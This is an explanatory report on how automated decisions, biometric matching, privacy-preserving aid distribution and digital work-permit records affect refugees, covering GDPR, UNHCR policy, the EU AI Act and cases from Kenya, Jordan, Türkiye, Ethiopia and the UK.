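Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions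 must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Paragraph 41 of UNHCR's General Policy has similar exceptions but is weaker. It covers only harmful decisions, does not require consent to be explicit, and allows the authorisation to come from a UNHCR policy or administrative instruction, so the agency can give itself permission. Paragraph 42 requires UNHCR to assess and reduce the risks but does not say that a person may ask for a human decision.

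Paragraph 41 is also outside the part of the policy that lists data-subject rights, and the Review Committee can only hear complaints about those rights. On a literal reading, a refugee could complain that UNHCR failed to mention an automated decision, but not that it made one. She might get round this by objecting to the use of her data and complaining if UNHCR rejected the objection.

An organisation may be able to avoid both the General Policy's and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a person approve what the software proposes. Suppose software ranks 2,000 households for cash and proposes to reject 400 of them, and an aid worker has four hours to approve the rejections, or 36 seconds for each. Under the General Policy, a decision is automated only if it is made "without review or intervention by an individual", and the aid worker's click is arguably an intervention. The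 GDPR's word "solely" leaves room for the same argument.

European regulators and courts have largely rejected it. The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but it didn't show what the reviewers knew or how they reached their conclusions, and the court found their role was little more than symbolic. A list approved at 36 seconds a household would be hard to defend under that ruling.

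The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to explain the result, because the lender might not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

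In a second credit case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court said in February 2025 what such an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. For an aid score, that would mean telling a family which details affected the result and how.

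These rulings leave open how much reliance is too much. SCHUFA also concerned two separate companies, so an NGO that both calculates and uses a score could try to argue that its case is different. It would need evidence, such as a record of how often and why its staff had rejected the software's proposals. The rulings do not bind UNHCR. Its policy could be read the same way, since a glance would not normally count as a "review", but no outside court can require that reading. Kenya's Act has a rule close to Article 22, and also requires the organisation to tell the person in writing about a solely automated decision and lets the person ask for a new one.

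### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, by contrast, classifies a system by its intended purpose, so adding a human approver doesn't take it out of the high-risk class. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

Annex III of the Act, by which the European Union (2024) defines most high-risk uses, has four entries on migration:

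- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk posed by a person who enters or wants to enter an EU country
- helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents

Another entry covers eligibility for essential public benefits, including decisions to reduce or withdraw them. Work permits have no entry of their own, but software that assesses a combined residence and work permit would probably come under the third item.

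A system on the list is not always high-risk. For example, its maker can exempt it if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate or predict something about them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show which systems the Commission would exempt. Software that sorts scanned visa files into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could be exempt, but not if it also labelled documents "useful" or commented on an applicant's credibility. According to the Commission, software that gives a person a risk flag is profiling them, so it can't be exempt even if a border guard makes the final decision.

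Splitting a system into parts doesn't keep it out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In one of the European Commission's examples, an AI model calculates how often travellers on various routes overstay, and a separate set of fixed rules applies those rates to named people. The two parts together are high-risk, even though neither would be alone. A fixed rule that uses no AI, such as refusing cash to every household above a certain income, is outside the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover it.

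### NGOs and UN agencies under the Act

The entries on migration and public benefits apply to systems for use by public authorities or on their behalf. According to the European Commission, an organisation acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated work to it or asked for its help in specific cases, but not if the organisation acts voluntarily for itself. A charity in Greece that uses AI to decide who gets its own donated clothes is therefore outside these entries. If the Greek state hired the charity to assess who qualified for essential state support, the same kind of software would be high-risk.

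The Amsterdam NGO's work in Kakuma is harder to classify. The Act applies to users established in the EU, apparently even when they use a system elsewhere. But the NGO's own cash programme is not a public authority's, and the Act doesn't specify whether a programme the NGO ran for the Kenyan government would count as one. The category for migration risk expressly concerns entry into EU countries, so it wouldn't apply.

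UNHCR has no general exemption from the EU AI Act, which exempts international organisations only for certain law-enforcement and judicial cooperation, and only with adequate safeguards. The Act can also apply to users outside the EU if the system's results are used inside the EU. A risk flag that UNHCR attached to a resettlement file for the Netherlands might meet this condition, particularly if Dutch officials had requested the check. The draft guidelines make this less certain because they describe third parties that act for an authority as "private entities", which UNHCR is not. In any case, immunity would prevent enforcement against UNHCR, but it would not protect a Dutch authority that used the flag or a company that sold the software in the EU.

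### Current dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| System | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| New high-risk systems on the Annex III list | 2 December 2027 |
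| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| AI in the EU's large migration and police databases, if in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

Other older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The Commission's May draft set the cut-off for "older" at 2 August 2026, but the final regulation ties it to the new start date. An NGO that puts a high-risk tool into service in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could avoid the high-risk duties indefinitely, unless the tool is intended for public authorities.

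People affected by a high-risk system will also be able to ask the organisation using it to explain the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for the outcome. Unlike the right in Article 22, this one applies even if the decision isn't solely automated. In practice it can't start before December 2027, because the Act doesn't classify any of these systems as high-risk until then.

Some provisions already apply. The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, including some forms of social scoring. The European Commission says that ranking migrants over time by their behaviour or personal data may fall under this ban, especially if authorities use the score in unrelated settings or to treat people badly. The 2026 regulation also lets organisations use sensitive data to look for bias in an AI system where this is strictly necessary. For example, an NGO could use refugees'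 ethnicity to check whether its aid scores disadvantaged a minority, but only if other data would not be enough. It could not share the ethnic data with other parties and would have to delete them once it had corrected the bias.

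## Fingerprint, iris and face matching

Biometric matching is the most widely used AI on refugee files. Organisations use it to look for duplicates at registration and to confirm the identity of people collecting food. The same scanner can serve both tasks, but the harmful mistake is different in each. A false match at registration makes an honest newcomer look like someone trying to register twice, while a missed match at a food distribution means a family goes home without food.

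### From scan to decision

UNHCR's fingerprint system captures images automatically and, according to Biometric Update, keeps collecting them for 30 seconds while software scores their quality. The score needed to pass starts high and drops over the 30 seconds to the lowest level UNHCR will accept. Someone with clear prints may pass at once, while a bricklayer with worn ridges is more likely to pass near the end. Every later comparison depends on the stored images, and the poorest of them probably belong to the people whose fingers are hardest to read.

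Software then converts each image into a template, a list of numbers that is quicker to compare than a picture. *Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes iris templates of 2,048 or 10,240 ones and zeros, and face templates of 512 numbers. Two scans of the same eye never give the same template, because eyelashes, glare and the angle of the head change the image, so the software measures how much two templates differ. For irises, it counts the positions where they differ, leaving out any hidden by an eyelid or a reflection.

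Suppose 2,000 positions are readable. Two scans of one eye might differ at 200 of them, while scans of two different eyes would differ at about 1,000, because each position has roughly an even chance of matching. A threshold of 640 would separate these two cases easily. But it would wrongly reject blurred scans of the same eye that differ at 700 positions, and wrongly match the rare pair of strangers who differ at only 630.

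Verification compares a person's fingerprint, iris or face with one stored record, while a search compares it with every record in the database. Jefferies described a plan in Panama to verify people before they received cash, once UNHCR had enrolled more than 60% of about 3,700 people.

A stricter matching threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. EdalatNejad and colleagues argue that humanitarian organisations should let some people register twice rather than turn away someone entitled to aid, which calls for a strict threshold at registration. The same principle calls for a looser threshold at food distributions, where a missed match denies someone food, so one setting will not suit both tasks.

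If a search finds a match, staff should compare the photographs, names and family details before anyone acts on it. A correct match may have an innocent explanation. The person may have registered in another country, gone home and fled again, or may appear as a child in a relative's old file. Staff might then reopen the earlier file, move it to the new country or merge the two files.

A correct match can also lead to a wrong decision. The software correctly identified the young Kenyans, but officials refused them identity cards because they wrongly assumed that anyone in UNHCR's database was a foreigner. According to Loiselle, these young people were among an estimated 40,000 Kenyan citizens found in the database when the government took over refugee registration in 2016.

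### Names and birth dates from identity documents

The officer who checks a match relies partly on names and birth dates, which often come from an identity document. Software reads an image of a passport or card and fills in the name, sex, nationality, birth date, document number and expiry date. Passports make this easier because they have two lines of machine-readable text below the holder's photograph. These lines include check digits calculated from the document number and the dates, so the software can usually detect a misreading in those fields. The check digits don't cover the name, and a handwritten birth certificate has none.

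Names can cause errors even when the software reads every letter correctly. The machine-readable lines use only the Latin letters A to Z, and Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so one Arabic name can become Mohamed, Mohammed or Muhammad. All three are correct, but a computer that looks for identical text will treat them as three people. It may also mistake a grandfather's name for a surname, because many refugees come from places where people don't use family names.

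*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) lists varying transcriptions, typing mistakes and approximate birth dates among the common errors in aid records. Its software handles them by splitting names into short overlapping pieces and comparing the pieces. With two-letter pieces, "Mohamed" and "Mohammed" share six of their seven distinct pieces. "Mohamed" and "Muhammad" share only two of eleven, so the method also needs other details from the record.

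Estimated birth dates cause the opposite problem by making different people look alike. When nobody knows the date, officials often enter 1 January. Suppose a camp has 2,000 people born in 1990. If their recorded birthdays were spread evenly, five or six people would share each date. If officials had entered 1 January for half of them, 1,000 people would share that date, and a match on it would be almost no evidence that two records belong to the same person. This practice also hides duplicates, because a person may have an estimated date in one file and the real date in another.

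Converting dates between calendars adds smaller errors that are harder to spot. The year 1370 in the Afghan solar calendar ran from March 1991 to March 1992. If a document gives only the year, software must choose between 1991 and 1992, and for a teenager a similar choice could decide whether officials treat them as a child. Older Afghan identity papers often give a person's age in a certain year instead of a birth date, so the birth year is uncertain there too.

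No public test appears to show how often document-reading software makes these mistakes on refugees' papers. An organisation can limit the damage by keeping the name in its original script next to the Latin spelling, marking estimated dates as estimates, and asking the refugee to check the result before it enters the file.

### How many false matches to expect

Even a very low false match rate can produce many errors in a large database. One search returns, on average, about N × f false matches, where N is the number of records and f is the false match rate for a single comparison. UNHCR does not appear to publish f for BIMS, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The table uses 13 million records, the total reported in early 2024, and the 1.9 million people registered in 2025.

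| Assumed false match rate | Expected false matches per search | Over 1.9 million new enrolments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13 | 24.7 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.13 | 247,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.013 | 24,700 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00013 | 247 |

Both inputs are rough. Loiselle puts the number of people in BIMS at the end of 2023 at 15.7 million, which conflicts with the lower total and would raise every result by about a fifth. But UNHCR describes its individual registrations as "often" biometric, so fewer than 1.9 million people gave new scans.

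An officer can't judge how likely a match is to be correct without knowing how common duplicate registrations are in that place. If 1% of the 1.9 million people were already registered and the system found them all, there would be 19,000 true matches alongside the 24,700 false ones. More than half of all matches would then be false, and an officer who treated each one as fraud would usually be wrong. Rausch and colleagues cite estimates that up to 15% of aid registrations are duplicates. At 15%, there would be 285,000 true matches, and only about 8% of all matches would be false.

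Small databases have the same problem if the matching is less accurate. EdalatNejad and colleagues say that error rates for a single finger, eye or face are typically between 0.01% and 5%. With 10,000 records and a false match rate of 0.01%, a search would produce one false match on average (N × f = 1). Some searches would produce several and others none, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or 63%, and most new arrivals would look like duplicates.

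Combining several scans solves much of this problem. If four fingers each have a false match rate of 1% and all four must match, the combined rate is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Two irises at 0.01% each give the same result. At that rate, only one new arrival in 10,000 would face a false match in a programme with 10,000 people, but a database of 13 million would give 0.13 false matches per search, or about one for every eight searches. UNHCR can achieve a lower rate because it takes ten fingerprints and two iris scans.

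This calculation assumes that errors in different fingers are unrelated, which is optimistic because someone who mixes cement is likely to have worn ridges on every finger. Requiring every finger to match also makes the system miss more duplicates. If each finger fails to match 2% of the time, the system could miss up to 8% of duplicates.

### Error rates for different people

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. False match rates were high for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and were also elevated for women, children and old people. Face matching has improved since then, so those tests are a poor guide to the error rate of a current product, but they are still a good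 reason to test a product on the people who will use it.

Such differences would matter a great deal in a large search. If f were one in a billion on average but 100 times higher for one group, comparing a member of that group with 13 million similar people would produce 1.3 false matches instead of 0.013. Real databases are more mixed, but most people in a single camp share an origin, and many are children.

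UNHCR has particular reason to be careful as it moves towards face matching. Jefferies wrote that the agency used its photographs mainly for printing on identity cards and registration documents. A picture good enough for a guard to recognise someone may be too poorly lit or too old for software to match reliably. A photograph taken at age five will be of little use for a remote check ten years later.

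Fingerprints are hard to read in small children and old people. Small children have fine, closely spaced ridges that spread apart as they grow, and old people have drier, flatter skin. European Commission researchers who analysed more than 400,000 prints in 2018 found that image quality was poor in the youngest children and fell again in old age. UNHCR's lower age limit of five years excludes the children whose prints are hardest to read, but there is no similar upper limit for old people, some of whom collect food for their households.

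Manual work wears down fingerprints but not irises, so an iris scan is a simple alternative for people whose fingerprints can't be read. Cataracts and eye injuries can also make irises unreadable, so some people will need a check that uses no biometrics.

There is little public evidence on how well matching works for refugees. UNHCR could add to this evidence without collecting anything new. Its staff already look at matches, and the agency could publish how often they reject one, broken down by age, sex and type of scan. It could also publish how often scanners fail to recognise people at distributions, with the same breakdown.

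### What biometrics save

Many refugees have no papers, and biometrics let an organisation recognise them without any. A woman who flees one camp for another without her card can look into a scanner to recover her file, including the records of her children and her medical needs. She doesn't have to prove her identity or describe what happened to her all over again. This is the best argument for biometrics, and it holds even if no one has committed fraud.

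The argument donors hear most is that biometric matching prevents duplicate claims. UNHCR began scanning irises in 2002 to stop Afghans returning from Pakistan from claiming help more than once. Loiselle quotes a 2008 UNHCR paper that called iris scanning "important in securing the support and confidence of donors". Voluntary contributions made up 85% of the agency's budget, so donors' confidence was worth a lot of money even if the scans caught few people.

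The best-known savings figure comes from Kenya. In October 2013, WFP and UNHCR began checking fingerprints at food distributions in the Dadaab and Kakuma camps, and they later reported savings of more than $1 million a month. They calculated this by multiplying the drop in the number of people collecting food by the cost of a ration.

That method counts everyone who stopped collecting food as a saving. Some had probably held several ration cards, and ending those duplicate rations was a real saving. Others may have left the camp or died, and an ordinary headcount could have removed them from the list without fingerprints. Refugees whom the scanner failed to recognise, or who stayed away because they distrusted it, would also lower the bill, but their missed meals should not count as a saving. Some of the 40,000 Kenyans in the refugee database had probably also registered because they needed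 food, and removing them saved WFP money without reducing that need.

A fingerprint check confirms who collected a sack of food, but a dishonest official can still sell sacks from the warehouse or hand out less than the full ration.

Fingerprint checks probably reduced waste in Kenya, since duplicate cards were common enough to make a large drop plausible. But the published figure is best read as an upper limit. A fairer estimate would subtract the cost of equipment and staff, compare the camps with similar ones that had only done a new headcount, and find out why some people had stopped collecting.

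### Aid cards that keep the data with the family

Handing out food requires much less information than UNHCR's database holds. Staff need to know that a household is entitled to food and has not yet collected it this month, and they can check both without knowing anyone's name. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has worked with cryptographers on systems that do this. Its policy is to store each person's biometric template on a device that person holds, whenever possible.

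*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with four parties: the households, a registration station run by the ICRC, a distribution station that an outside organisation may run, and an auditor. At registration, staff decide what a household should receive, often after asking village elders. They give one or more household members a smart card that stores the entitlement and a random secret, which is the same on all the household's cards.

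When someone comes to collect, the station sends the card the number of the current month and a list of cancelled households. The card checks that its household is not on the list, then combines its secret with the month to produce a random-looking tag. It sends the tag and the entitlement to the station with a digital signature. If a son collects in the morning, his mother's card will produce the same tag in the afternoon, and the station will refuse a second ration. The household's tag will be different next month, so the station can't link visits from different months.

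The auditor needs to know how much food went to real households, but not which household received what. For each collection, the card therefore creates a commitment, a number that hides the size of the ration and prevents anyone from changing it later. The formula is C = gᵐhʳ, where m is the ration, r is a random number, and g and h are public values. Multiplying two commitments adds the rations inside them, because gᵃhʳ × gᵇhˢ = gᵃ⁺ᵇhʳ⁺ˢ. If three households receive five, three and four bags, the station can prove that the total is twelve without showing the auditor each amount.

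Staff at the registration station therefore know who the households are but not when they collect. Staff at the distribution station see a valid card and the number of bags. The auditor sees the total and how many households came.

Wang and colleagues built the system on an ordinary smart card. With 512 households on the cancelled list, a collection took less than five seconds, including 3.3 seconds to process the list. This processing time grows in proportion to the list's length, so handling 5,000 cancelled households would take more than half a minute, and a long-running programme would have to issue new cards from time to time. A smartphone version also finished within seconds with 1,024 cancelled households.

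The size of the ration can still identify a household. The privacy proof covers only households with the same entitlement, so if only one family in a village is large enough to receive eleven bags, the staff at the counter will know who has come. The smart-card version also stores the same signing key on every card, so anyone who extracted it from one card could make false cards that the station would accept. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers can't extract the key, but their smartphone version does not depend on that assumption.

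The system cannot detect whether someone later forces a recipient to hand over the food. A fingerprint template on the card can stop a thief from using it if the scanner is trustworthy. Multiple distribution stations must exchange lists of used tags, or a household could collect at each one.

*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (Luvison, Chatel and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from fixed rations to a budget that families can spend in local shops. This is harder because two cards must draw on one balance without communicating with each other. The system keeps all households' balances in an encrypted database that shopkeepers can reach. When a customer pays, the card reads and updates the balance without revealing which entry it used, then signs a proof of payment. The shopkeeper later sends these proofs to an ICRC office, which checks the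 total and pays it.

The shopkeeper learns only that the customer is entitled to aid and has enough money left. The ICRC office and the auditor learn the total for each shop and the number of purchases. Luvison and colleagues built a prototype, which they consider practical for medium-sized programmes.

A dishonest shopkeeper who controls the database can break this privacy by restoring an old copy. Suppose two families with equal budgets each spend everything in one shop, and the shopkeeper wants to know which came first. The shopkeeper restores the database to the moment between the two purchases. When a member of one of the families comes in with another card, the shopkeeper tries to charge the full budget again. If the payment goes through, that family had not yet spent its money, so it came second. The cards can detect the restored copy only afterwards, which deters a shopkeeper who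 fears being caught but does little against one who is about to leave town or is working for an armed group.

### Searching for duplicates without a readable database

Keeping templates on cards doesn't help find people who register twice, because someone who wants a second card will leave the first one at home. The organisation has to keep some biometric data to compare new arrivals with. Janus, which EdalatNejad and colleagues also designed with the ICRC, keeps these data in a form that no single office can read.

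Janus involves two offices, a registration station near the people who need aid and a biometric provider, such as ICRC headquarters in Geneva. In one version, the station splits each template into two random-looking shares. If part of the template is 1011 and the station picks the random number 0110 as one share, the other share is 1101, which has a 1 wherever 1011 and 0110 differ. Each office keeps one share, and neither share reveals anything about the template without the other.

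When someone new arrives, the station scans their fingers or eyes. The two offices then jointly compare the scan with every stored template without reassembling any template in readable form. The station receives only a yes or no answer. If the answer is no and the person is eligible, the offices split and store the new template. In either case, the station deletes the scan. The provider learns neither the template nor the answer. The offices can also replace both halves with new ones from time to time, so a thief who steals one half this year can't combine it with the other half stolen next year.

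EdalatNejad and colleagues tested three versions on a laptop, using random numbers in place of real biometrics.

| How the version protects templates | People in database | Time and data sent, two irises | Time and data sent, four fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits them between the offices | 1,000 | 39 seconds, 0.93 GiB | 52 seconds, 2.36 GiB |
| Encrypts them at the station, with the key at the provider | 8,000 | 40 seconds, 56 MiB | 4.4 seconds, 155 MiB |
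| Locks them in a protected part of the station's processor | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB | Under 0.05 seconds, under 1 KiB |

The fastest version is also the easiest to attack, since researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors. EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend the encrypted version for large programmes. It suits the ICRC, whose programmes usually have 1,000 to 10,000 recipients, but as it stands it would be too slow for UNHCR. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, checking one person's four fingers against 13 million people would take about two hours on the same laptop. UNHCR could use many faster computers, or search only the records from neighbouring countries. The narrower search would miss some duplicates but produce fewer false matches.

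Janus does not protect anyone if the two offices work together against the refugees, or if the station secretly keeps the scans. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. A plain database can show an officer the photograph of the person who seems to match, and the officer may be able to tell at a glance whether they are the same person. Janus returns only the fact that a match exists, so the officer has nothing to compare, and a woman it wrongly flags can't show that the matching record belongs to someone else. An organisation that adopts it needs a very low false match rate and another way to decide disputed cases, such as asking people who know the family.

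The xDup system by Rausch and colleagues checks for people who have registered with several organisations, using names, birth dates and similar details instead of biometrics. Some organisations now check for duplicates by turning each record into a scrambled code and comparing the codes. This offers little protection, because anyone who knows a person's details can produce the same code and search for it. It also misses a match if one letter of a name is different.

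With xDup, a local aid team converts each record into a string of 511 ones and zeros, so that similar records give similar strings. It splits the string in two, as in Janus, and sends the halves to computers at the headquarters of two different organisations. The computers compare the new record with those of all the other teams, and the local team combines the two halves of the result to learn which of its new registrations resemble another team's record, and which team holds it. The headquarters learn nothing about individuals unless they combine their halves. A committee from the local teams then compares the two full records and decides whether they belong to the same person.

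xDup missed 0.57% of duplicates and wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 new people when tested on invented records made to imitate common errors. It could do worse on real records, especially in a camp where many people share a few names and an estimated birthday. Rausch and colleagues estimate that checking 2,048 new people against 131,072 existing ones would take about three hours, while an earlier secure method would need more than ten days. A single check takes 7 to 11 seconds, which is fast enough to run during a registration interview.

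xDup needs no fingerprints, so a leak would not expose anything a refugee can never change. But xDup works only if people give their real details and someone can confirm them. Where many refugees have reason to hide their names, or where no elders or neighbours know them, biometrics will find duplicates that xDup misses.

Encryption also can't stop anyone who is allowed to search either system from finding out whether a particular person is registered. Searching Janus requires that person's fingerprint or eye, while searching xDup takes only a name and a few details. Headquarters can also switch off a Janus station that an armed group has captured. Rausch and colleagues suggest limiting the number of searches, which would stop someone from checking a list of thousands of people but not a police officer looking for one person.

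## Work permits and legal status as machine-readable records

A scanner can confirm that a woman is the person in a refugee file, but an employer also needs to know whether she may work, in which job and until when. That information usually comes from a few database fields that one ministry fills in from the records of several others, and she can lose the job if any of those records is wrong.

### One permit in Jordan

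Syrians in Jordan can get three kinds of work permit under the Ministry of Labor's rules, *The Comprehensive Guide of Principles for Issuing Work Permits For Non-Jordanian Workers* (2026). An ordinary permit covers one employer and one occupation, and a temporary permit covers cash-for-work and similar projects. A flexible permit lets the holder work for any employer within a group of occupations.

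The baker first needs a service document, which the Interior Ministry issues to Syrians. He then takes an 85-dinar medical examination and applies at a trade-union office, according to UNHCR's *What are the work permit requirements for Syrian refugees?*. The permit normally starts on the date he entered Jordan, as shown on the service document, so an error in the Interior Ministry's record of that date carries over to the permit. He must also register with social security and pay the full 21.75% contribution himself, according to UNHCR's *Social security for flexible work permits*. Renewing the permit requires the service document and another medical examination.

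An inspector checking a baker's permit has to compare his job with the permit's occupational group. Jordan's Ministry of Labor lists bakers under craft work and waiters under sales and services, so a permit for craft work lets him work as a baker but not as a waiter. If a database returned only "valid" or only "craft worker", the inspector could not tell whether the permit covered the job.

A Syrian worker may not know that his flexible or temporary permit has ended, because an employer or representative can cancel it without him there. Cancelling an ordinary permit usually requires both worker and employer to attend. Employers can also report foreign workers to the police for deserting their jobs, and the record shows the worker as at fault until the report is found to be false. If that happens, the ministry stops the employer from getting permits and lets the worker have one with another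 employer.

Many permits lapse. The Jordan Times' *For Syrian refugee Ahmad, end of work permit access deepens struggle* describes how Ahmad's manager paid 10 dinars for his first permit but refused to renew it when the price rose. UNHCR counted 90,152 permits for Syrians in 2023 and 54,586 in 2024, the year Jordan let a fee waiver end. Ahmad's record would show that his permit had expired, but not that his employer had refused to pay for a new one.

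### Simpler and more complicated systems

Türkiye removed the work-permit requirement for people under temporary protection in June 2026. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the change could make registered employment easier for roughly 1.1 million working-age Syrians. They must now request an exemption form through a government website instead. The system generates the form automatically if they accept an undertaking and meet the conditions, according to UNHCR's *Work Permit Exemption*.

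The application does not ask for an employer's name, a workplace or a contract, so a change of job no longer makes the form out of date. But the form is valid only in the province printed on it, and only together with the person's temporary protection card. If the system produces no form, the applicant has to ask the provincial migration office why. An outdated address could therefore stop someone from working legally before any official has looked at the case.

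Refugees in Ethiopia may need a work permit for a job, a business licence to trade, or a residence permit to join certain projects or live outside a camp. Getting a business licence involves the trade ministry and a tax number from the revenue ministry. *From Policy to Practice* (Perez and Rozo, 2025) found that these offices coordinated poorly, and that staff in some places could not verify documents or print permits.

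| | Jordan, for Syrians | Türkiye, under temporary protection | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission depends on | Service document and medical examination | Temporary protection record | Often a job offer or proof of self-reliance |
| Main limits | Employer, project or group of occupations | Province; no self-employment or reserved professions | Type of activity; residence rules |
| Issued by | Labour ministry | Migration authority's online system | Refugee agency and several ministries |

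By April 2025 Ethiopia had issued 28,842 of these documents, enough for 5.2% of working-age refugees. Only about 1,150 of the documents (4%) were work permits. A refugee often needs a job offer to get a permit, but an employer may hesitate to offer a job to someone who doesn't have one. The permit figures also show where applications were processed, which isn't necessarily where the refugees live or work. If a model used these figures to predict local demand for jobs, help could go to the wrong region.

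### When a valid permit looks expired

Suppose 100,000 people renew a permit every year, spread evenly over the year, and the database takes 14 days after expiry to show each renewal. About 274 permits expire each day, so the number that wrongly appear expired at any time is:

100,000 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ 3,836

Everyone in the scheme spends two weeks a year in this position. An employer who checks on a random day has a 3.8% chance of getting the wrong answer. Cutting the delay to two days would reduce the number to about 550.

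Renewals are rarely spread so evenly. If all the permits expired on 31 December, all 100,000 people would appear to have no permission in the first two weeks of January. Fee-waiver deadlines can have a similar effect, because people hurry to renew before the fee goes up.

A separate entry for "valid, renewal pending" would prevent most of these errors. If officials eventually refuse one renewal in twenty, the new entry would let about 190 people at a time keep working whose renewals are later refused, but it would stop the database from wrongly barring more than 3,600 others. The law has to allow people to work while a renewal is pending, and employers have to accept the entry.

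A British case shows why the entry is needed. UK law extends a migrant's existing permission while the Home Office considers a renewal. Cecilia Adjei, a healthcare assistant, had this extension but no document to prove it, and her employer suspended her. In June 2024 the High Court in London ruled that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by failing to give people in her position digital proof of their status.

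Copies of the record create further delays. An employer may check a website once and file the result, while a bank or aid agency may store the expiry date in its own database. After a renewal, these copies may be out of date even though the ministry's record is correct. Police officers face the same problem if they search a copy that updates only once a week. Each stored result should therefore include the date of the check, and nobody should dismiss or detain a person without checking again.

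Some host governments find it difficult to renew documents promptly. Kenya issued 15,149 refugee identity cards in 2025, and UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) describes continuing delays in issuing and renewing them. The same report puts the share of refugees and asylum-seekers with recognised identity documents at 99.81%, so a high share does not guarantee that renewals are on time.

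### Mismatched names and merged records

When an employer checks a permit and the worker's name is spelled differently across records, an exact search may miss a valid permit, and a looser one may find somebody else's.

The United States has measured this problem in E-Verify, which employers use to check new workers' details against government records. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2010 that E-Verify had immediately confirmed 97.4% of about 8.2 million new workers in one year. The system also produced 22,512 name mismatches, about three-quarters of them for US citizens. The auditors warned that Arab and Hispanic workers were at greater risk because their surnames may vary between documents. These figures are old, but any register that compares names across offices can have the same fault.

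Officials can make a wrong decision if they skip a second check that the system prompts them to do. In 2017 the same auditors examined SAVE, which US agencies use to check immigration status before granting benefits. They found that most agencies did not complete the additional steps when the first search was inconclusive. Applicants could lose benefits because an official treated an unfinished search as a negative result.

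At the end of 2024 most of Britain's physical residence cards expired, and online records called eVisas replaced them. A worker generates a code, and the employer enters it on a government website to see the worker's photograph, right to work and any end date. If the website fails or the record is wrong, the worker has no card to show instead. In March 2024 The Guardian reported, from leaked documents, that a Home Office database held wrong names, photographs or immigration status for more than 76,000 people. The errors occurred because the system had joined details from two or more people, a problem called "merged identities".

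When two people's records have been merged, the error is harder to correct than a spelling mistake, because changing the photograph for one person may break the other's record. Overwriting also makes errors hard to correct. Suppose a labour ministry extends a permit to next December, but every night its database imports the refugee agency's older file, which still shows this December. A clerk who corrects the date will find it wrong again the next day. The ministry and the agency need to agree which of them controls each field, and the system should keep the previous value, the time of the change and the office that made it. Without that history, a refugee who uses the right to rectification may get one copy corrected while the faulty source remains.

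### When the record is right

Accurate records can also harm refugees. A social security entry might show that a man started work in March, although his permit began in June. If labour inspectors share the entry with the migration police, he could be detained and his employer fined. The employer may then dismiss other refugees to avoid further checks.

According to a survey that Perez and Rozo cite, 71% of employed refugees in Ethiopia's camps work for themselves, mostly informally, and around 40% report working outside their camp without a permit. Some refugees fear that applying for a permit will draw legal scrutiny or harm their chances of resettlement. Others worry about losing aid, which is the main source of income for 78% of refugees in the camps. Ethiopia's 2024 directive doesn't require permit holders to give up aid, but local officials may take a permit as a sign that a family can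 support itself.

A Jordanian legal-aid group told The Jordan Times that Syrians had similar fears even when a permit cost only 10 dinars. More convenient application forms won't remove these fears. A government could state in law that a permit alone does not end aid, and bar migration police from using permit applications to find past informal work. Aid agencies could ask about a household's income directly, since a permit shows only that someone is allowed to earn money.

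Türkiye's new form collects less information that could expose an employer, but the employer still has to register the worker with social security. The worker then needs a family composition document from the migration office to get health insurance for dependants. The details left off the new form therefore appear in other government records once the job begins.

### Kenyans recorded as refugees

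Kenya's double-registration case began around the Dadaab camps, where Somalis fleeing civil war settled from 1991. The area is poor and drought-prone, and many Kenyan citizens there are also ethnic Somalis. Some of these citizens registered as refugees to get food rations, medical care or schooling, and a few hoped to move abroad. Okata (2026) reports in *Stateless at Home* that parents often registered their children. UNHCR introduced biometric registration at Dadaab in 2007, and the government took control of the database in 2016.

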